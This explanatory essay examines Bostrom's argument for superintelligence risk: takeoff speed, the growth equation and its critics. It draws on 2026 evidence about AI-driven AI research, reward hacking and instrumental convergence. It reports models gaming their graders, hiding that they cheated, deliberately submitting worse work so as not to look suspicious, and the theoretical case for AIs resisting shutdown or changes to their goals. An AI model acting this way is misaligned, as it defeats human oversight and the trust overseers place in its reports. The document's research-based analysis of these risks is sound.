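Bostrom compares neurons with transistors to show how far a machine could go beyond Einstein. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second at most, while signals between processors can travel at the speed of light. Slow nerve signals limit the size of a brain, because they would take too long to travel between the parts of a very large one. Bostrom calculates that if a signal must cross the system and return within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain has to be smaller than 0.11 cubic metres, but an electronic one could be as big as a dwarf planet. Software has the further advantage that anyone with enough computers can copy it quickly, and the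 copies can share what they learn.

These figures are good evidence that human intelligence is far below the physical limit, but not that anyone will approach the limit quickly. Transistors were already ten million times faster than neurons when Bostrom gave his talk, yet AI was still far behind people because nobody had written the right programs. The brain also makes up for some of its neurons' slowness by having nearly 100 billion of them work at once, and Bostrom accepted in 2014 that its total computing power still compared well with a computer's.

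### Takeoff and decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence the takeoff. It begins when a machine roughly matches an ordinary adult who has the books, computers and other aids available in a rich country. It ends when the machine is vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. How long the takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it starts, so someone could believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff to last a week.

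Bostrom distinguishes three speeds:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments would have time to negotiate treaties, and engineers could try one safety method after another.
- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could use the laws and security systems they already had, but would struggle to build new ones.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. Almost everything would depend on preparations that people had already made.

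He considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, though he does not rule the slow one out.

The faster the takeoff, the more the rest of Bostrom's argument matters, because a flaw in a machine's goals does less harm if its makers have years to find it while the machine is still weak. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends this point to politics. New laws on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space would normally take long deliberation and much trial and error, and rapid progress would leave no time for either.

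Speed also affects whether a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. Bostrom examined six technologies that the superpowers competed over, including the atomic bomb and the space satellite, and found that the second country was between one month and five years behind the first. Lags like these are longer than a fast takeoff, so the leading project would probably finish its takeoff before its nearest rival had started. In a slow takeoff, several projects would probably advance at the same time.

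A moderate takeoff might or might not leave one project far ahead of its rivals. Bostrom imagines one that lasts a year, with a rival six months behind. After nine months the leader reaches the crossover, the point at which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. The leader reaches superintelligence three months later, in month 12, while the rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. Spying and imitation might narrow the gap, but Bostrom thinks an AI, having no disgruntled employees, would keep secrets better than a human organisation.

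### The growth equation

Bostrom expresses the speed of the takeoff as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = design effort ÷ recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is its rate of increase. O is design effort, as distinct from steering power, and can come from people or from the system itself. R is recalcitrance, or how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. Bostrom describes the equation as "merely qualitative" until someone finds a way to measure the three quantities, but it still shows how much depends on the behaviour of R.

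Suppose that the machine's intelligence, I, starts at 1 and that time is measured in years. People contribute a constant 1 unit of design effort, and the machine contributes half a unit for each unit of its intelligence, so the total effort is O = 0.5I + 1. If recalcitrance also starts at 1, intelligence initially grows at 1.5 units a year.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, the equation becomes dI/dt = 0.5I + 1, and its solution is I = 3e^(0.5t) − 2. Intelligence grows exponentially because a more intelligent machine does more work on improving itself, and I reaches about 443 after ten years.

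If recalcitrance instead rises slightly with intelligence, so that R = 0.1I + 0.9, then R goes up by only 10 per cent when I doubles from 1 to 2. As I grows, the constants matter less, and the ratio of O to R approaches 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. The machine can never gain more than 5 units a year, so I must be below 51 after ten years. The actual figure is about 34.

The final case assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. Dividing by 1/I is the same as multiplying by I, which gives dI/dt = 0.5I² + I. The solution grows hyperbolically, becoming infinite after about 13 months. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the assumption would have to fail before then.

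| Recalcitrance | I after 1 year | I after 5 years | I after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (R = 1) | 2.9 | 35 | 443 |
| Rising (R = 0.1I + 0.9) | 2.8 | 14 | 34 |
| Falling (R = 1/I) | 19 | infinite after 13 months | – |

The crossover comes when I passes 2, because the machine's contribution of 0.5I then exceeds the people's contribution of 1. This takes about seven months whether recalcitrance is constant or rising. Bostrom thinks explosive growth is especially likely just after the crossover, but if recalcitrance is rising, growth doesn't change dramatically there.

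The value of a head start varies just as much. Suppose two projects follow the same path, one six months behind the other. When the follower has been going for ten years, the leader is about 29 per cent ahead if recalcitrance is constant, but only about 6 per cent ahead if it rises. If recalcitrance falls, the follower's intelligence is about 3 when the leader's becomes infinite. A decisive strategic advantage is therefore far easier to imagine if recalcitrance falls than if it stays constant or rises.

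Bostrom's own illustration also assumes falling recalcitrance. In it, human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and the curve becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. He presents this as one of many possible paths.

### Whether improvement gets easier at the human level

Bostrom uses a jigsaw puzzle to show that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making further progress, can fall as well as rise. The edges are easy, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because few gaps remain. He gives several reasons why AI might become easier to improve at around the human level. Programmers might be missing only one insight, and finding it could take a system from well below human level to well above it in one step. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old, but read enormously faster,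 could absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. If a human-level program ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy it thousands of times more computing power.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, found these reasons weak. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the group's guide to the chapter, Grace pointed out that spare text and spare hardware can each provide only one boost, and that developers would probably have used them up before reaching human level. This largely happened. Language models became capable by training on text from much of the internet, and they already run on huge numbers of expensive processors. Bostrom did allow that the first human-level AI might need costly supercomputers and therefore be hard to scale up.

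Grace's broader complaint was that the chapter lacks quantitative estimates. Interest and investment may increase once an AI looks promising, but many technologies attract investment without taking over the world. Bostrom's argument requires a project to reach a crossover, where it contributes more to its own progress than everyone else does, but he does not estimate how much design effort would increase or how far away the crossover is.

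The guide uses Google to show how demanding this condition is. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so it makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. Google would get strong feedback only if its products did a large share of its employees' work.

The guide also examines whether extra effort speeds up progress. Public funding for renewable energy research rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but several measures of technological progress continued in nearly straight lines. The guide does not investigate why, and energy research may be a poor comparison for AI. The example still shows that research spending is an unreliable measure of optimisation power (O).

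### The case for rising recalcitrance

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, based an objection to Bostrom on rising recalcitrance. If a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one, R may increase in proportion to I. Growth then settles to a steady rate instead of exploding, as in the example with a ceiling of 5 units a year.

Benthall also incorrectly writes that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility" of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. When Bostrom introduces the equation, he says that the easiest improvements often come first and that recalcitrance then increases. He expects this to happen eventually with emulations (computer copies of human brains). He also argues that a fast takeoff could occur even if recalcitrance increased moderately, if design effort grew quickly enough. But the two worked examples in his book use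 constant and falling recalcitrance, so Benthall did supply a case missing from Bostrom's mathematics. The case is important because even a gentle increase in recalcitrance can prevent an explosion if it continues long enough.

Benthall's second argument is about prediction, which almost any intelligent activity requires. A system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better assumptions or getting better data. Calculations cannot become more accurate once they are exact, and the hardware limits how fast they can run. Benthall argues that a system has no intelligent way to improve its starting assumptions without data. That leaves better hardware and better data, and a program cannot get either just by rewriting itself. To learn how a new drug affects people, for example, somebody has to give it to people and wait.

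This is a good reason to doubt that an isolated program could become superintelligent in an afternoon. The argument is weaker for a system with money and employees, which could buy processors and pay for experiments. Such limits also show only that growth must stop somewhere, possibly far above human intelligence. Mathematics needs hardly any new data, and neither does much of programming, the skill most useful for improving AI. Benthall concedes that the argument is not decisive.

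In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) points to historical evidence that good ideas become harder to find in many fields. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad argues that employing artificial researchers would not solve this, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

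Thorstad also disputes the evidence for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom appeals to Moore's law, the observation that computing power per dollar doubled about every 18 months. If roughly constant effort produced this growth, then R must have been falling in proportion to 1/I. But effort was not constant, and economists Thorstad cites found that keeping Moore's law going took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

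That correction matters less than it might seem to. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and the number that engineers add each year by the same amount. If research effort grew only eighteen-fold, the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Recalcitrance therefore fell by that factor if intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors, but rose eighteen-fold if each doubling adds a fixed amount of intelligence.

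Thorstad also argues against treating intelligence as proportional to hardware. Between 1972 and 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million, and it is hard to believe that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. These results depend on the choice of scale, though. In chess, an extra 400 rating points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in ratings means exponential growth in those odds.

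If growth is slower than Bostrom expects, the danger remains, but the argument for it needs more support. Thorstad says its defenders would have to explain how one system could dominate the world when rivals had time to catch up, how a less powerful machine could destroy humanity, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to better-informed successors. These demands are reasonable, but under the growth equation, machine intelligence could still rise far beyond human ability even when recalcitrance rises, as long as improvement continues.

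### AI doing AI research in 2026

When Bostrom and Benthall wrote, AI contributed almost nothing to its own design. By late 2026 it was doing a substantial part of the work, so researchers could start to measure the feedback in the equation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that it has not reached this point and that doing so is not inevitable.

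Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Campbell (2026) reported the figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It depends on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. By this estimate, the machine's contribution to O grew quickly, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster the models improved. Even if Claude had done its 26 per cent instantly and the other 74 per cent had taken as long as before, the work as a whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast.

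METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the overall effect by sending staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR compared the recent growth of Anthropic's scores on an index of AI capabilities with their growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration. According to a summary by Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

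These figures put Anthropic below the crossover. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 2, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the difference, then AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. This estimate is rough, because the contributions of people and machines may multiply instead of adding. It may also overstate AI's contribution, since most of the speed-up came from AI helping researchers and not from AI working alone. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

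Making researchers faster speeds up progress by a smaller factor, partly because they still have to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that people would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed, or people working about 40 times as fast. The same improvement in AI would therefore speed up further progress much more under Redwood's estimate than under Anthropic's.

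An AI that chose better experiments could avoid some of this delay. The Next Web describes an experiment in which Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. If its choices keep improving, O could grow even with a fixed supply of computers. However, choosing the next step well is a different skill from deciding which problem deserves years of work.

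Progress can also accelerate when recalcitrance falls for reasons unrelated to AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method like this makes further gains easier for a while, much as Bostrom's missing insight would, but it did not take AI from below human level to superintelligence in one leap.

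There is little direct evidence about recalcitrance (R). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises METR's finding that there were no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. He argues that simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's finding counts against the idea that recalcitrance is already rising steeply. But in the worked example, constant and rising recalcitrance lead to almost the same intelligence after one year (2.9 and 2.8), and the results differ by a factor of 13 only after ten years. A year or so of rapid progress is therefore poor evidence about whether recalcitrance is constant or rising.

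## What strong optimisation does with an incomplete goal

Bostrom's third premise implies that, however quickly machine intelligence grows, a goal that looks harmless in a weak machine may turn out badly in a strong one. In the talk that Amara transcribes, he concludes that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser to maximise some objective x should make sure that the definition of x "incorporates everything you care about". This seems far too demanding, since people give each other incomplete instructions all the time and the results are usually fine.

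### How more power can make things worse

Bostrom's smile-making AI behaves well while it is weak because more smiles then mean happier people. Once it is stronger, it can produce even more smiles with electrodes. This would deprive people of nearly everything else, but its goal includes only smiles. King Midas's wish likewise made no exception for his food or his daughter, presumably because he never imagined that they were at risk.

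Suppose there are 100 units of some resource, of which x units go to one thing people want and y units to another. People value the result at √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The AI's goal is to maximise √x alone. At the start, each use gets 20 units and the other 60 are unused.

| Situation | x | y | AI's score | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
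| Weak optimiser | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| Strong optimiser | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Best for people | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |

The weak optimiser takes only the idle units because it cannot reach the others. Its goal leaves out y, yet people end up close to the best possible result, and anyone watching would conclude that the goal was good. The strong optimiser uses up all of y to raise its score only from 8.9 to 10. The last unit it takes adds 0.05 to its score and reduces the value to people by 0.95.

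Even so, people are better off with 10 than they were with 8.9, so an incomplete goal does not guarantee disaster. Much depends on whether more of one thing can make up for the loss of another. If people instead value √x × √y, they have 20 at the start, 40 with the weak optimiser and 0 with the strong one. Midas faced this kind of loss, because no amount of gold can replace food.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several features of the world, the AI's goal includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among them all. If the AI's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the AI could still trade a little of an omitted feature for a little more of one its goal includes, so it would not have finished.

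Their second theorem gives the conditions under which people's losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing any feature to an extreme must eventually take more from people than it gives them, and the omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. In the square-root example, the damage stops at 10 because y cannot go below zero.

Taken literally, Bostrom's rule is too strict. A designer can safely leave out anything that does not compete with the goal, and an AI that stops optimising at some point may do little harm. But it is hard to know in advance what will compete with the goal. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an evolutionary algorithm that was set to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The engineers had not considered radio part of the problem, but the algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals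 from nearby machines.

Adding rules afterwards does not help much either, because each rule blocks one way of pursuing the goal without changing the goal itself. Bostrom's smile example resembles a serious 2001 proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard to teach a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent one to produce as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the most efficient way to satisfy the recogniser would be to make vast numbers of tiny animatronic figures. If the programmers insisted on real humans, the machine could use drugs, and if they banned drugs, it could stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

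*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the problem to commercial contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation, and concludes that designers should expect a permanent gap between an AI's goal and what people want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can still do well if they keep revising the goal. Somebody who steps in at x = 80 and y = 20 and has the AI raise y to 50 gets the full 14.1. Ovid's Midas has a similar escape, because the god lets him wash the gift away in a river.

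Revising the goal works only if people notice the problem in time and the machine accepts the new goal. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the Midas problem as only the first step in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Later steps include the claims that the machine would resist correction and could defeat any attempt at it.

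### Goals specified wrongly and goals learned wrongly

Bostrom's rule concerns the definition of x, and it assumes that a designer writes the goal down and the machine adopts it. Current AI systems acquire whatever goals they have through training, which can instil the wrong goal even when the definition is right.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* describes an AI trained this way to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win the race, but they based the reward on the game's score, which goes up when the boat hits targets along the course. The AI learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. It did exactly what the reward encouraged,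 but the designers had misspecified the goal by choosing the wrong reward.

Langosco and colleagues rewarded another AI for opening chests, which required keys. The reward was correct this time, but the training levels had many chests and few keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers moved the AI to levels with many keys and few chests, it turned out to have two goals, collecting keys and opening chests. Collecting keys was a misgeneralised goal, meaning one that fits the training but differs from what the designers intended. GPT-OSS-20B's habit of picking up useless keys in Arghal and colleagues' mazes looks like a mild case of the same thing.

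More varied training can help, but not reliably. In another of Langosco's experiments, an AI trained to find cheese in a maze learned instead to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was. The problem persisted even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training. Checking the definition of x would have exposed the mistake in CoastRunners, but not the problems with the chests or the cheese, because x was defined correctly in those experiments.

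### The objection that AI now understands what we mean

Unlike the boat and the key collector, language models have an idea of what their designers want, so many critics think the image of a genie who takes every wish literally is out of date. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* observes that the classic arguments come from a time when the most advanced machine learning did things like rank search results.

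Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the objection for language agents, which are language models inside a larger program that stores their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated town had the goal of running in a local election. It spent the day persuading its neighbours to vote for it, without anyone having to translate the goal into mathematics.

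This matters because misspecification happens in the translation. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. With a language agent, they could write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" and rely on the model's common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent would also finish the boat race, and would collect only as many keys as it had chests to open. If, say, a colour and a shape always occurred together in its surroundings, its users could tell it which one mattered.

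Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much safer this makes advanced AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had multiplied four probabilities to get a risk of about 10 per cent that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe by losing control of human-level AI. They cut two of these probabilities by a factor of ten and halve another, which reduces the risk to about 0.05 per cent. More modest cuts reduce it to 1.9 per cent. The figures are illustrative, and they depend on the agent actually pursuing the goal in its file.

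*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple test of the objection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and which gives every living person tumours so that it can run more medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with this sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours, it refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

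Thorstad accepts that some AI goals will be slightly wrong, but nobody would need to worry about an AI that valued green tea a little too highly. Bostrom's argument requires an AI so indifferent to people that it would accept their total loss of power, and Thorstad finds that the known cases of wrong goals come nowhere near this. Many of them involve very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations.

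The square-root example supports him up to a point. Suppose the AI maximises √x + ½√y, so that it values y half as much as people do. Even with control of all 100 units, it chooses x = 80 and y = 20, and people get 13.4 out of a possible 14.1. If it gives y a tenth of the proper weight, they get 10.9. Weighing something wrongly can therefore do much less harm than omitting it. But the harm is limited here because of the square roots. An AI that had learned to maximise x + 0.9y would give everything to x, even though 0.9 is close to the correct weight of 1.

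### Understanding a value and acting on it

Bostrom anticipated the objection. *Superintelligence 12*, the reading group's guide to his chapter on such failures, summarises his answer as being that the machine does know what we meant, but its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant. Soares compares this with how human beings understand the process that made them but feel no obligation to serve its "purpose". We know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but we don't conclude that contraception is wrong.

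This answer is strongest against a machine that acquires a fixed goal first and an understanding of people later. Language models develop in the opposite order. They first learn from human writing what people mean and value, and developers then train them to behave in particular ways. Developers can therefore try to make this later training draw on what the model already understands, which the designers of the CoastRunners AI could not do. Whether they succeed is an empirical question, and asking a model what it would do is a poor way to answer it.

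METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compared what a model does with what it says. One task asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's code found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it as its own, and stopped the software from timing it properly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. In a different task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

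Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o cannot rule out behaviour like this, because o3 also gave the right answer when asked. METR's evidence has limits too. On some tasks o3 answered that its tricks were what the user wanted, and it may have treated others as puzzles where loopholes were allowed. Cheating was rare in most of METR's tests. It occurred in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but was more than 43 times as common on another, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR judged the harm fairly mild. Human testers with money at stake almost never did anything similar.

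*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) looked for this behaviour in eight settings, five of which did not involve programming. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one article was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary for the empty file. Another setting tested whether a customer-service model would withhold the link for rating its performance from angry customers. Every leading model tested exploited its instructions at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least.

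They also compared four pairs of models in which developers had made one from the other by reinforcement learning on reasoning. The extra training raised the rate of exploitation by between 32 and 170 per cent. The increase averaged 301 per cent in programming tasks and 43 per cent elsewhere, which fits the idea that models carry over habits from their training. Longer reasoning also raised the rate, but only weakly, and every model behaved better with longer reasoning in at least one setting. These results give some support to Bostrom's view that stronger optimisation makes a flawed goal more harmful, but they fall well short of showing that it always does.

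The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how the evaluators counted the cheating.

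Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured because the cheating was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and disclosed it. A second evaluator, Apollo Research, found that the model mentioned being in a test far less often than its predecessor did. The model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without writing that down.

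### Models that learn to please their grader

A model might cheat because it has picked up a few bad habits, or because it has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards. The second would be a misgeneralised goal that is especially hard to detect. During training, satisfying the grader's criteria and doing what developers want usually require the same behaviour, so developers can't tell which goal the model has by observation alone.

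Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used training because a model that reads such claims in a prompt may suspect that it is being tested.

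They applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found it could not finish its programming task without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The effect of the model's belief about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

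The 9 per cent result is as troubling as the 87 per cent result, because a developer who saw only the first would think the model was honest, when much of its honesty depended on its prediction of what would score well.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. They also come from one run and mostly short programming tasks, and planting a belief may change a model in unintended ways. The researchers did check the method on models with known tendencies. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to cheat shifted towards the grader's preferred programming style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

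The findings weaken one of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments. They thought that even if the language model inside an agent had goals of its own, it would be unlikely to act on them because it would not know that its words were controlling an agent. Developers now train models to act as agents, and some of those models reason about who will check their work. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on a Claude Mythos model that obtained the correct answers to a test without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

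Broader training, which Thorstad hopes will remove such errors, is also less likely to work for reward-seeking than for keys and chests. Collecting keys fails when the levels change, whereas pleasing the grader works in every environment that has one. In *Physics of RL*'s simple mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. A toy model cannot establish what happens in real models, but it shows that variety need not help.

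Reward-seeking is still far from Bostrom's electrode scenario. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seekers are easier to defend against than models that plot towards a long-term goal. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current task, so many copies would have no shared goal, and people could satisfy many of them with few resources. The paper still warns that the risk of losing control would be enormous if these models became wildly superhuman.

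### An AI that learns what people value

Bostrom's remedy requires an AI both to learn our values and to be motivated to act on them. In 2015 even the learning looked very hard. Soares worried that a system trained only on examples of happy people and suffering people might conclude that happy-looking puppets were as good as happy people, because nobody would think to include puppets in the data. A system that asked about unclear cases might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and hills before asking whether the people needed to have brains.

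Language models have largely solved this part of the problem. They rate brains as more important than breezes, and GPT-4o identified the flaw in Russell's cancer cure without special instruction. Bostrom's idea of using the machine's own intelligence to work out what we value has held up well.

The AI's motivation is a harder problem. In a single sentence of the talk, Bostrom says that the AI would pursue our values or would "perform actions that it predicts we would approve of". These differ whenever the AI can fool us. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a simulated robot whose human trainers rewarded it for grasping a ball. It learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The trainers approved without getting what they valued. A superintelligence that aimed at our predicted approval would have the same incentive to deceive us and far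 better ways to do it, unless "approval" meant what we would think if we knew all the facts.

Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that training with a grader can produce the wrong one of these two motives, and that correcting it will be difficult, since punishing a reward-seeker for bad behaviour may only teach it more about what the grader rewards.

Developers have ways to limit the damage. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat at programming went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Three measures worked against this: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and telling it during training that the cheating was acceptable. As the article's title indicates, cheating does not always spread in this way. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues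 found that models exploited their instructions much less when they could abandon an impossible task or were explicitly told not to use a particular loophole, although neither measure stopped the behaviour completely. Explicitly forbidding a loophole also requires somebody to have thought of it first.

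## Why an AI might treat humanity as an obstacle

People could correct a badly chosen goal if the machine let them, but Bostrom's fourth premise is that most goals would give the machine a reason to resist. In the talk that Amara transcribes, his example is the AI that turns the planet into a giant computer to solve a mathematical problem. People are "threats" to it because they could stop it from finding the answer.

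The example is older than the talk. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) traces a version of it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He imagined a machine that turned the Earth and everyone on it into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026, without a takeover. Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, so the proof did not test Minsky's idea. But it does illustrate that seizing a planet is worthwhile only if the problem is too hard for the computers already available, or if the goal never ends, like calculating the digits of pi.

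The AI Bostrom describes has two separate reasons to harm people, neither of which involves hatred. People might interfere with its work, and they occupy resources that it could use. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, Bostrom writes that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources".

Human interference would matter to the AI only while people could still stop it, but the resources people use would remain useful to it however strong it became. The atoms in human bodies would hardly be worth collecting, because humanity's total mass is less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's. The more serious conflict would be over land, energy and a climate that people can survive in.

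### Five things that most goals make useful

Bostrom generalises from such examples in his instrumental convergence thesis. He claims that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that attaining them would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values.

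Bostrom credits the underlying idea to the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who published it in 2008. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives" and expected them in any advanced AI "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge, and he means something more like the reason people have to file a tax return. Both men describe what happens by default, which leaves open whether designers can prevent it.

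Bostrom lists five convergent values and describes the limits of each. The first is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so even an AI that placed no value on its own existence would often try to keep running. But a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any particular computer, as long as something with the same goal survives.

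Bostrom therefore considers the second value, keeping the same final goals, more basic than survival for software. If somebody turns a paperclip maximiser into a stamp collector, the world will contain fewer paperclips, so the maximiser has a reason to prevent the change. The promise-keeping bargains that Miller and colleagues describe are one exception, but there are others. An agent might have the goal of becoming more compassionate, or it might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more memory than it is likely to be worth.

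Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this second value in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once an agent has dropped a goal, they argue, it no longer has that goal and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. But Bostrom's argument concerns the moment before the change, when the paperclip maximiser still has its goal and can foresee that changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

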